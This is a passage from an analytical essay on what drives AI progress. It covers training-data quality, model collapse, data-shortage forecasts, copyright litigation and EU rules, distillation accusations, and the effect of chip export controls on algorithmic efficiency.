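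If the two gains were fully independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold. Measured together, they came to 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the period. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of overlap among components. The benchmark scores suggest more independence, because separate effects for each recipe and each dataset, added together, explained 88 percent of the variation across all 49 combinations. But each combination had only one training run, so chance may have affected the pattern.

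The larger doubt is that the experiment's biggest runs used roughly a ten-millionth of the compute of today's largest. A small model has limited capacity and gains a lot from seeing only good text, while a large one may be able to absorb bad text without much harm. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that filtering helps less as compute grows and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Many improvements to training recipes also exist to keep very large runs from failing, so they look nearly worthless in small ones. Both effects would make the experiment overstate data's share at the frontier.

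Beren Millidge argues more broadly that most algorithmic progress is really data progress, and Epoch AI considers his the best argument for that view. He points out that labs have moved from barely sorted web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want their models to do. Labs also spend heavily on this data, and Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. Millidge's most telling comparison is between Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3, which have almost identical designs. Qwen3 is much more capable, and he attributes nearly all of the difference to data.

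Nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, provides a rough check. It cost $73 to train, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) splits this 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering for particular machines and 8-fold from better data. These factors multiply to 600 because the author, who has never trained a language model, chose them to fit. The split therefore shows little more than that data could account for a large share of the saving.

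Gundlach and colleagues explained all but 6.5-fold of the historical gain mostly through factors other than data, which is the most obvious objection to Millidge. But like Ho and colleagues, they measured loss on ordinary text. A dataset full of worked mathematics may make a model much better at solving equations while barely improving its predictions of Wikipedia text. The two sides are therefore partly measuring different things, and what Millidge measures is closer to what users of AI care about.

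Epoch AI also objects that some studies still find very fast progress even though they deliberately leave out models trained on synthetic data or on another model's outputs. This objection is harder to answer. It also matters what labs could have bought instead. Most older web datasets that Gundlach and colleagues reviewed were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, although the makers of one newer dataset claimed a 10-fold gain.

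Better data probably explains a large part of recent gains on benchmarks and a smaller part of older gains in predicting text. In both cases, a forecaster who adds a separate trend for better data to the usual threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency counts some progress twice.

### How models improve their own training data

The classifier behind UltraFineWeb is a small example of how algorithms in turn affect data, since it is a model that selects training data for later models. More capable models can also rewrite a confusing page as a clear lesson, or generate thousands of worked solutions and keep those with the right answer. This work suits automation because an AI research agent can train small models on competing datasets and compare the results. But if the benefits of filtering do fade with scale, the agent might choose the wrong dataset for a large model.

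Labs also train models in reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks with automatic scoring. For example, a model might have to fix a program, and the environment runs tests to check the fix. Training then makes successful behaviour more likely. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the example of Mechanize, a startup that builds difficult environments out of real software. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from.

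The value of an environment depends on the model that uses it. Many training methods give a model a batch of attempts at the same task and reinforce those that did better than the others. If all of them fail, or all succeed, there is nothing to learn. With 64 attempts, the chance of getting a mixture is

1 − p^64 − (1 − p)^64,

where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that 64 attempts include both successes and failures |
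|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 5% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 6% |

A weak model learns almost nothing from a hard task. Once a better algorithm or better earlier training raises its success rate to 5 percent, the same task becomes useful in nearly every batch. This is a reinforcing loop, since learning from the task raises the success rate further. It becomes a balancing loop as the success rate nears its maximum, because the model has mastered the task and someone has to build a harder one.

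More capable models can also help create training tasks. According to Forethought, setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers and then ask a model to recover them from the product. It is much harder to write an automatic test of whether a model chooses experiments well. Forethought thinks that automating AI research may require separate training data for many parts of the job, because what models learn in one environment still carries over only weakly to others.

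### Model collapse

Errors can build up when models learn from text that earlier models wrote. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The models got steadily worse. In this kind of decline, called model collapse, they lose the rarest material first.

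Suppose a fact appears on one page in every thousand, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a thousand pages for its successor. The chance that none of them includes the fact is

0.999^1000 ≈ 37 percent.

If a rare fact is missing from the text a model generates, a successor trained only on that text can't learn the fact or pass it on. Common facts are rarely lost this way. Over many generations of models, the text becomes more uniform, and the models' own mistakes make up a growing share of it.

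The result depends on throwing the old data away. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random tenth of the original text in each generation, the damage was much smaller. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the data in each generation with adding to it. In a simple statistical model (linear regression), replacement makes the error from noisy data grow in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. If each generation instead adds a new batch to everything before it, the error grows as

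1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

After ten generations this sum is about 1.55, and it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Each new batch matters less because it joins a larger pool that still contains the original human data.

A check from outside the model also helps. A program that passes its tests is useful training data whether a person or a machine wrote it, because the tests add information that the model didn't have. Labs already keep human text and test a lot of what their models produce, so they are unlikely to see the full collapse found in the first experiment. A milder problem remains because, as Forethought notes, purely synthetic data often works less well with current methods than a mixture that includes some human writing.

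### The forecast that text would run out

Training datasets have grown much faster than the supply of human writing. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI predicted that labs would run out of high-quality text before 2026. Two years later, they revised their paper, *Will We Run Out of Data?*, and predicted a later date, because carefully filtered web pages had worked well and models could be trained on the same text several times without much loss. They estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected the largest datasets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

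The date depends heavily on how labs choose to divide their compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters, and training it would take

6 × (1.5 × 10¹³) × (3 × 10¹⁴) = 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

That is hundreds of times more than the largest runs today, which Forethought puts at around 10²⁶ FLOP. But labs often train smaller models on much more text than the rule specifies, because a small model is cheaper to run for customers. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, the same stock of text would be enough to train a model of 150 billion parameters, using only 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Villalobos and colleagues allowed for this and warned that such overtraining would bring the date forward.

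They forecast the use of one kind of data, and labs have since changed the data they use. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis that found OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. Forethought thinks the shortage of good internet text did hold back progress in 2025, but that reinforcement learning made up for it.

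The estimate of the stock of text may still prove about right, but anyone who read it as the date when AI progress would stop has been wrong so far. As good text grew scarce, labs had more reason to find methods that needed less of it. Forecasters can easily miss this balancing loop if they extend the demand for text and hold everything else constant.

### Can a shortage of data stop an acceleration?

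The question matters most for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up even though compute stays nearly constant. Forethought argues that data shortages would slow such an explosion but not stop it.

Forethought is least worried about the quantity of data, because software progress consists of getting the same ability from less compute and less data, and because researchers can reuse one dataset for many experiments. It considers quality a bigger problem. So far, labs have improved their data mostly by drawing on what people already know, either by filtering data better or by paying experts to demonstrate their work. That can't take AI systems beyond the level of the best human experts. To go further, they would have to create better examples from scratch, which would take compute.

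The third problem is that training data may not cover new algorithms. Today's models understand Transformers because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. If an AI system invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and current models learn poorly from a handful of papers. AI systems might therefore make their own training obsolete and become worse researchers. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". Labs could address it by having AI write the missing material or by finding algorithms that learn from fewer examples.

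Forethought mainly argues that these data problems would slow every step by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months without data problems. If data problems make each take 50 percent longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

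The argument fails if the handicap grows. Suppose it lengthens the first step by a factor of 1.5, the second by 1.5² and the third by 1.5³. Each step then takes 18 months, so progress no longer accelerates. Forethought expects the handicap to stay constant because every new method starts without a library, and because the problem disappears once AI learns well from few examples. That is plausible for the paradigm tax but less obvious for quality, because checking work may get harder as the work moves further beyond what people understand.

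Past data gains are also a poor guide to future ones if they came from a supply of human-produced data that is running out. In the experiment with yearly recipes and datasets, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, doubling about every 18 months. With better recipes alone, it would have risen 1.24-fold a year and doubled about every 39 months. At that small scale, losing the data gains entirely would have cut the speed of progress by slightly more than half, close to the largest slowdown Forethought expects. The loss would probably be smaller in practice, because AI systems would keep making some better data of their own. Forethought also says that data in many fields is already near the level of human experts, apparently without a slowdown so far.

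The strongest counterargument is that many algorithms may improve only when labs train larger models on more data, in which case holding compute constant removes part of the gain. Forethought accepts that this could halve the return on software research and "very plausibly block" an explosion, but classifies it as a shortage of compute. That classification makes little difference to the date of an explosion. Tadepalli puts the return from efficiency at 1.07, and progress fades if the return is below 1, so even a small reduction could make progress fade.

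His range for that return runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so it gives neither side much support. The biggest reason the range is so wide is that the annual rate of efficiency progress is uncertain. According to Tadepalli, knowing that rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while knowing all five of his other inputs would remove only 24 percent.

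## How do rules on data and AI training affect each other?

A lab can run short of data because not enough text exists or because it isn't allowed to use some of the text that does. Labs partly caused the legal shortage by training their first large models on public web pages, mostly without the owners' permission. Once the owners saw what the models could do, some blocked the companies' crawlers (programs that copy web pages) and others sued. Developers then looked for data elsewhere, and governments and courts are now arguing about those sources too.

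Progress in AI provokes restrictions on data, which slow progress. The restrictions also push developers towards substitutes, which weaken the restrictions' effect. Forecasts that treat the supply of data as fixed leave out both of these balancing loops.

### How websites keep crawlers out

A website's owner can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a public file called robots.txt. Crawlers can ignore the request, so some owners also block them technically or ban them in their terms of service.

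In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, which audits training data, checked about 14,000 web domains behind three widely used training datasets. Within a year, site owners had fully closed off about 5 percent of the text in one of them, C4, and 28 percent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent of C4.

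The restrictions removed nothing from C4, which dates from 2019 and is still available to download. The owners had stopped the collection of new and updated pages, but existing copies were unaffected. Established labs also have private crawls from before the restrictions, and a new company can't download those.

More recent measurements show a smaller share of sites blocking crawlers, but they aren't directly comparable with those of Longpre and colleagues. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 9.5 percent of the websites it examined blocked the crawler of Common Crawl, whose public archive of the web many developers train on. Only 4 percent blocked Google's search crawler, so at least 5.5 percent allowed Google but blocked Common Crawl. This study counted every site once, while Longpre and colleagues measured amounts of text and looked separately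 at the most important sources.

The same 2025 study found that more sites have blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, since the company announced it in summer 2023. Part of that rise was inevitable, because sites couldn't block GPTBot by name until they knew the name. Growth may also have slowed. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites a study of popular sites in which the use of rules about AI crawlers grew rapidly and then more slowly, while a small but growing number of sites explicitly allowed the crawlers.

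Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for many websites, announced that it would add a line about AI training to the robots.txt files it manages for customers. The number of sites with such rules can therefore jump because one company changed a default, even if few site owners changed their minds.

### What US courts have decided

US copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the original.

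In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a language model on books was fair use but building a library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each. Statutory damages could have been anything from $200 to $150,000 a work, so the total for the same works could have been anywhere from $96 million to $72 billion, a range too wide to be of much use to most forecasters.

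Anthropic's settlement with authors and publishers covers only past copying. The authors and publishers kept any claims over the output of Anthropic's models and over anything the company has done since 25 August 2025. According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), two groups of lawyers and one class member have filed appeals, which could delay the payments.

Another California judge was less sympathetic to AI companies in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but Meta still won on fair use. According to Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, the judge held that training a language model is usually not fair use, but that the authors' lawyers hadn't built the case they needed.

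The first appeals court to rule on AI training ruled against Ross Intelligence, a legal research company, on 29 September 2026. Ross wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, whose editors write short summaries of points of law called headnotes. Ross's contractors used the headnotes to write practice questions for its search engine. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the court found that copying 2,243 headnotes was not fair use, largely because Ross used them for the same purpose as Westlaw, to help people find relevant law. Ross could also have written its questions from about ten million free court opinions that it had.

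Ross's system didn't generate text, so the appeals court's ruling for Thomson Reuters doesn't settle whether OpenAI or Anthropic may train on copyrighted work. But the ruling does make it riskier to train on a competitor's material in order to replace that competitor. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed in 2021, citing the cost of the case (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). The appeals court ruled five years after Ross closed, too late to affect what the company built.

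*New York Times v. OpenAI*, filed in December 2023, concerns generative AI. News publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works, and the judge had not yet ruled on fair use in early November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If OpenAI lost and had to pay the $3,000 per work that Anthropic agreed to in its settlement, it would owe about $32 billion. That figure is only an illustration, since the court has already narrowed some claims and the damages are not tied to another company's settlement.

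The US government has sided with OpenAI in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit. It told the judge that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

The number of lawsuits keeps growing. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World counted 65 US copyright suits against AI companies in December 2025 (*Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States*) and 128 in July 2026 (*Map of US Copyright Litigation v. AI companies*). Some of the new plaintiffs had opted out of the Anthropic settlement, but the counts alone can't show whether the settlement encouraged people to sue.

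### Opt-outs and privacy in Europe

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the owner has reserved that right. For works published online, the reservation has to be machine-readable. A line in a site's robots.txt file may therefore determine whether copying is lawful in the EU, whereas in the United States it is a request.

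Since August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for identifying and respecting copyright owners' reservations of rights, and to publish a summary of their training content. The summary helps owners find out whether a developer used their work, so the rule could well lead to more copyright claims.

Privacy law adds a separate constraint, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data even if it is public. In June 2024, Meta postponed training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts after Ireland's data protection regulator asked it to. Meta began the training in May 2025. It kept releasing models in the meantime, so waiting about eleven months for this data didn't delay its AI programme by the same amount.

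The best measurement of the GDPR's effect on how companies use data covers a period before the boom in generative AI. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud computing provider. It finds that after the GDPR, European firms stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less processing than comparable American firms, an effect equivalent to a 20 percent rise in the cost of data. It also finds that data and computation are strong complements, meaning that a firm with less data has less use for computing power. If that holds for AI labs, rules that limit their data also reduce their demand for compute.

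The American comparison group makes this better evidence of cause and effect than a before-and-after figure. But the firms were ordinary businesses keeping their own records, and an AI lab that collects text from across the web may react differently.

There is less evidence on AI projects themselves. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build*, reviewed about 160 academic papers, news reports and other sources on why organisations abandon AI systems or never build them. The reasons included data protection rules, worries about intellectual property and difficulty collecting data, as well as cost and lack of expertise. The review shows that law can stop a project, but not how much AI development the law has prevented.

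### What developers use instead

In *Bartz*, Alsup also held that Anthropic could buy printed books and scan them, which gave labs a cheap alternative to piracy. If a second-hand copy costs $15, the 482,460 works in the settlement would have come to about $7 million before scanning costs. At that price, the law changed how a lab should obtain its data much more than how much data it could obtain.

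Labs can also pay to license data. Before listing its shares in 2024, the discussion site Reddit disclosed data licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. Some news sites now block all the popular AI crawlers except one, whose owner has a licensing agreement with them.

These licences may lead to stricter rules. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argued in the OpenAI litigation that a robust market in training licences already exists, so copying without a licence harms the owners. If judges accept this, every licence a lab signs strengthens the argument that all labs need one, which is a reinforcing loop. The judges in both California cases rejected the argument, partly because it is circular, since owners lose licence fees only if the law already entitles them to those fees.

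A third option is for companies to train on what their own users write, as Meta does. Labs can also generate data with models, and some use a competitor's models.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is common and not in itself illegal. Labs use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competitors. Copyright is unlikely to help the two companies much, since US law doesn't protect text without a human author.

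In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies had allegedly bought subscriptions in bulk and used proxies to get around geographic restrictions. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' AI strategy and said it made development significantly faster and cheaper.

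In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on the reasoning model R1 in 2025, the company's researchers denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but said their base model had probably absorbed some AI-written text from the web. The agencies say that DeepSeek did use distillation to train R1.

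Even if the agencies are right about what happened, it is hard to tell how much distillation mattered. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All of these sources have an interest in the answer.

A small amount of the right data can matter a great deal, so the quantity of text is a poor guide to its effect. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model underneath R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Even 100 billion tokens from American models would be less than 1 percent of that. But in an experiment in DeepSeek's R1 paper, a much smaller dataset made a large difference. After reinforcement learning, a model with 32 billion parameters solved 47 percent of the problems from a demanding American school mathematics competition. When the researchers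 instead trained it on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, it solved 73 percent.

This is good evidence that a small model learns quickly from a much larger one, but weaker evidence about a company whose best model is already close to its teacher's level. Copying alone also could not have put R1 ahead of the models it supposedly copied. Studies that leave out distilled models still find fast software progress (see the previous section), which also suggests that distillation is only part of the explanation.

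In the same month, the US government argued for freer access to published text and against Chinese access to model outputs. A forecaster who scores data policy on a single scale from loose to strict can't represent this combination. Reuters reports that distillation could also undercut US limits on chip sales, because it lets Chinese developers benefit from computing that an American lab has already paid for.

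### Have restrictions slowed AI down?

AI models improved rapidly from 2023 to 2026, while websites restricted access to their content and lawsuits multiplied. That rules out a dramatic slowdown, but the restrictions may still have slowed progress, because improvements in compute and algorithms could have hidden their effect.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested the effect directly in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* by training 1.5-billion-parameter models with and without pages whose owners had opted out by January 2025. Leaving those pages out made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge, but excluding the major publishers made them worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine. General facts are still available on other websites when some opt out, but the details of a clinical trial may appear in only one journal.

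The experiment can't show how opt-outs would affect today's leading models, which are far larger and better able to learn rare facts. It also measured the effect of opt-outs at only one point in time. A court ruling that required permission for all copyrighted text would remove much more text from training data.

There is better evidence that restrictions favour large companies. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement equals about two weeks of the compute and infrastructure spending that Epoch AI reported for the third quarter of 2026. But Ross shut down because of the cost of a single lawsuit. A company such as Meta also has its users' posts, which a startup can't crawl.

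The GDPR had a similar effect on the market for outside services that websites use, such as advertising and audience measurement. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 websites. A week after enforcement began, the websites used 15 percent fewer vendors for EU visitors. They mostly kept the biggest ones, so market concentration rose by 17 percent. It is still unclear whether AI training follows the same pattern, since large labs are also the most attractive companies to sue.

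### What a forecaster gets wrong

Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of 300 trillion tokens of public human text was for the amount that exists, and developers may be able to use only part of it. That sounds like a serious error, but fast growth in demand makes it matter less for the date when the text runs out. If the largest training datasets grow by a factor g each year, losing a share r of the text brings that date forward by

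ln(1/(1 − r)) / ln(g) years.

Suppose datasets grow 2.5-fold a year, and apply Longpre and colleagues' shares for C4 to all public text.

| Share of text that developers can't use | How much sooner the text runs out |
|---|---|
| 5% (sources fully closed in C4) | Less than 1 month |
| 45% (terms of service in C4) | 8 months |
| 90% (a made-up extreme) | 2.5 years |

The calculation assumes that all text is equally useful. If owners restrict the best sources first, as the 28 percent figure suggests, falling quality will matter sooner than falling quantity. The calculation also assumes that demand for text grows at the same rate whatever the rules, although labs have good reason to use less text when it becomes expensive.

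Substitution can cause a larger error. Suppose a lab wants 100 units of good data and new restrictions remove 40. Over the next year it replaces 30 of them, 10 by paying for licences and 20 by training on a rival's outputs (distillation). The rival and its government then stop half of the distillation, which removes another 10. The lab's shortage goes from 40 units to 10, then back up to 20.

A forecaster who assumed a fixed supply would have predicted no shortage. One who counted the restrictions but not the response to them would have predicted a shortage of 40, and one who counted both but nothing after the response would have predicted 10. The order of events also matters, because a block on a website can take effect at the next crawl, while *New York Times v. OpenAI* had gone almost three years without a ruling on fair use.

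## Do limits on chips slow better algorithms or encourage them?

Developers who lose access to chips can look for algorithms that need less compute, just as those who lose access to data look for substitutes. But this search also uses chips, because researchers have to train models to find out which ideas work.

A limit on chips sets off two feedback loops. In the balancing loop, scarcity makes efficient methods more valuable, so researchers look harder for them and effective compute partly recovers. In the reinforcing loop, fewer chips mean fewer experiments, so algorithms improve more slowly and effective compute falls further behind.

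The balancing loop would have to be very strong to cancel out a strict limit. Suppose export controls, which restrict what companies may sell abroad, hold one lab's compute constant while a rival's grows 3.3-fold a year, as fast as the world's stock of AI chips. If the rival also improves its algorithmic efficiency threefold a year, the restricted lab would have to improve its own 9.9-fold a year (3 × 3.3) to keep pace.

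| Restricted lab's yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Rival's lead in effective compute after three years |
|---|---|
| 4-fold (scarcity encourages better algorithms) | 15-fold |
| 3-fold (scarcity makes no difference) | 36-fold |
| 2-fold (scarcity slows research) | 121-fold |

So a shortage of chips can encourage a lab to develop better algorithms and still leave it further and further behind. The made-up example assumes that the two labs never learn from each other, but in practice they do.

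### How much compute does an invention take?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers need to improve algorithms. It lists 36 pretraining innovations that went into Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the earlier models behind those two. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations in the experiments that the original paper reported and noted the combined speed of the chips used.

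The experiments behind the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Eight of Nvidia's later H100 chips, running at 40 percent of their top speed, could repeat them all in about three and a half hours.

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Many of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers could check the result without training a whole model. Some still needed many chips at once. Developing ZeRO, a way of spreading a large model's training over many chips, took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

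Barnett then found that about half of the innovations would have been possible if researchers could have used no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. The share is roughly the same under a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

However, among innovations that used a measurable amount of compute, the amount rose 2.53-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware rose 2.14-fold a year. Computing power per dollar improves only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips can't explain the whole increase. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP. Eight H100s could repeat the Transformer experiments in an afternoon, but would need about ten years to perform that much computation.

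The biggest weakness of these figures is that they cover only published experiments, leaving out failed ideas, early trials and most of the later checks that a method still works at scale. If the true compute use were ten times higher, each innovation would have needed as much compute as the trend predicts for an innovation two and a half years later, and the caps would have ruled out more innovations. But researchers with few chips would probably waste less compute, for instance by stopping unpromising experiments early.

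Barnett also couldn't include the unpublished methods of closed labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs often work at the largest scale, so their innovations may have different compute requirements. The list doesn't cover the later stages of training, where labs have recently made much of their progress.

The count weights every innovation equally, although the Transformer alone accounts for most of the historical gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Its inventors would have stayed within either cap, but the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, so researchers limited to small runs would have missed most of the benefit.

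### How Chinese developers reacted

Barnett's figures come from a period when leading labs had plenty of chips, so they can't show how researchers behave when chips run short. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for a reaction in China around four US policy events. The first was the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidises American chipmaking. The others were new or tighter export controls in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

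The researchers counted forks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a project that a developer can use or change. Around the four events, developers classed as Chinese made an average of 143 more forks a week for every 1,000 projects related to language models, and those classed as American made 12 more.

Copying open software doesn't show that anyone is making it more efficient, so their evidence on research is more relevant. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers for topics such as compressing models, saving memory and running models on phones. After the October 2022 controls, Chinese papers on these topics increased in number relative to American ones.

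Both results fit the idea that scarcity encourages efficiency, but Jin and colleagues describe them as associations, and other explanations are plausible. DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the controls of December 2024, so developers may have been responding to that model rather than to the controls. The CHIPS Act didn't stop Nvidia from selling chips to China.

The study also uses the time of each fork to infer where the developer lives. Forks up to hour 17 count as Chinese and later ones as American. If the hours are in universal time, as GitHub's records normally are, the "Chinese" group includes the European working day and part of the American morning. The "Chinese" group also covers 18 hours and the "American" group only 6, so the "Chinese" count could rise more even if developers everywhere reacted in the same way.

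The comparison of research counts efficiency papers instead of measuring their share of all AI papers. Suppose China and the United States each publish 1,000 AI papers a quarter, 100 of them on efficiency. If China's total then doubles to 2,000, with 200 on efficiency, China gains a lead of 100 efficiency papers although its researchers are no more interested in the subject than before. China's actual output of funded AI research rose sharply relative to America's. A better test would use shares and include a third country that had the same AI boom but no trouble buying chips.

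### Two readings of DeepSeek

In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a model roughly as capable as GPT-4, for $5.6 million. It released R1 in January 2025, and the Nasdaq stock index fell more than 3 percent in a day.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) concluded that "scarcity fosters innovation". Labs with easy access to chips have less reason to use them efficiently. DeepSeek's engineers knew they couldn't win by amassing advanced chips, so they worked on cheaper ways to train models. In that case, export controls may have accelerated Chinese AI.

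A week later, RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) attributed the same success mostly to factors other than scarcity. DeepSeek had a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips from before the controls. It trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first US rules and which the United States didn't ban until October 2023. According to RAND, H800s performed as well as the banned H100s. Algorithms were also improving everywhere.

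V3 appeared 21 months after GPT-4. By a rough calculation, the general trend would have made training a model about 11 times cheaper over that period. The compute needed usually halves every eight months, which cuts it by a factor of 6.2. RAND also notes that hardware performance for the same cost doubles every two years, which cuts the price by a further factor of 1.8. V3 would therefore have been on trend if GPT-4's training run had cost about $63 million. OpenAI hasn't published that cost, but if it was several times higher, DeepSeek did better than the trend.

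DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was collecting chips long before they became scarce. He also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, which by his account had 100 graphics processors in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, only four other Chinese companies, all large technology companies, had as many chips as High-Flyer when it built its two data centres.

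IFP, an American think tank, quotes Liang as saying that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". That supports RAND's point that chip scarcity limits experiments, but a company can dislike a shortage and still become more efficient because of it.

RAND also argues that if less compute led to better innovation, startups with few chips would be ahead of companies that had spent more than $500 million on them. This is a weak argument, since most startups also lack money, staff and data. A shortage of chips might still help a well-funded lab that has 10,000 of them, even if it would ruin a lab that has ten.

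Chinese labs have kept developing efficient methods since then. Kyle Chan described several of them in testimony to a US House committee in April 2026. In a standard Transformer, the attention mechanism compares each token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is about 5 billion comparisons. DeepSeek's "sparse attention" compares each token with only a limited number of selected earlier tokens. If that number is 2,000, there are at most 200 million comparisons, or 25 times fewer, although selecting the tokens also takes some work. Z.AI adopted the method, while Moonshot developed a different design that can handle up to a million tokens.

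American labs publish less, so it is hard to know whether they were doing less of this. Both readings are probably partly right, but the evidence for stockpiled and permitted chips is more direct, because DeepSeek said which chips it used, while nobody can observe what it would have invented with more of them.

Even if scarcity caused the improvements, publication limits how much they help the country that makes them. Suppose a Chinese lab has a tenth of its American rival's chips and triples its efficiency. Its disadvantage shrinks from 10-fold to 3.3-fold. Once the rival reads the paper and copies the method, the disadvantage returns to 10-fold, but both labs have better AI than before. Export controls could therefore speed up AI progress worldwide without helping China catch up.

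### The chip limits of 2026

US policy changed direction several times after DeepSeek's success. In February, Tang and Tran (2026) wrote in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that a decision to let China buy Nvidia's H200 chips would help its companies make up for their chip shortage in the short term. By July, Moonshot was reportedly seeking more of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for Kimi K4, a much larger model than its K3 (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*).

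Chinese labs could also rent chips in other countries. Brookings pointed out this gap in the rules in January 2025, and a US rule to address it took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's export control bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026).

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires sellers to obtain a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies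 there.

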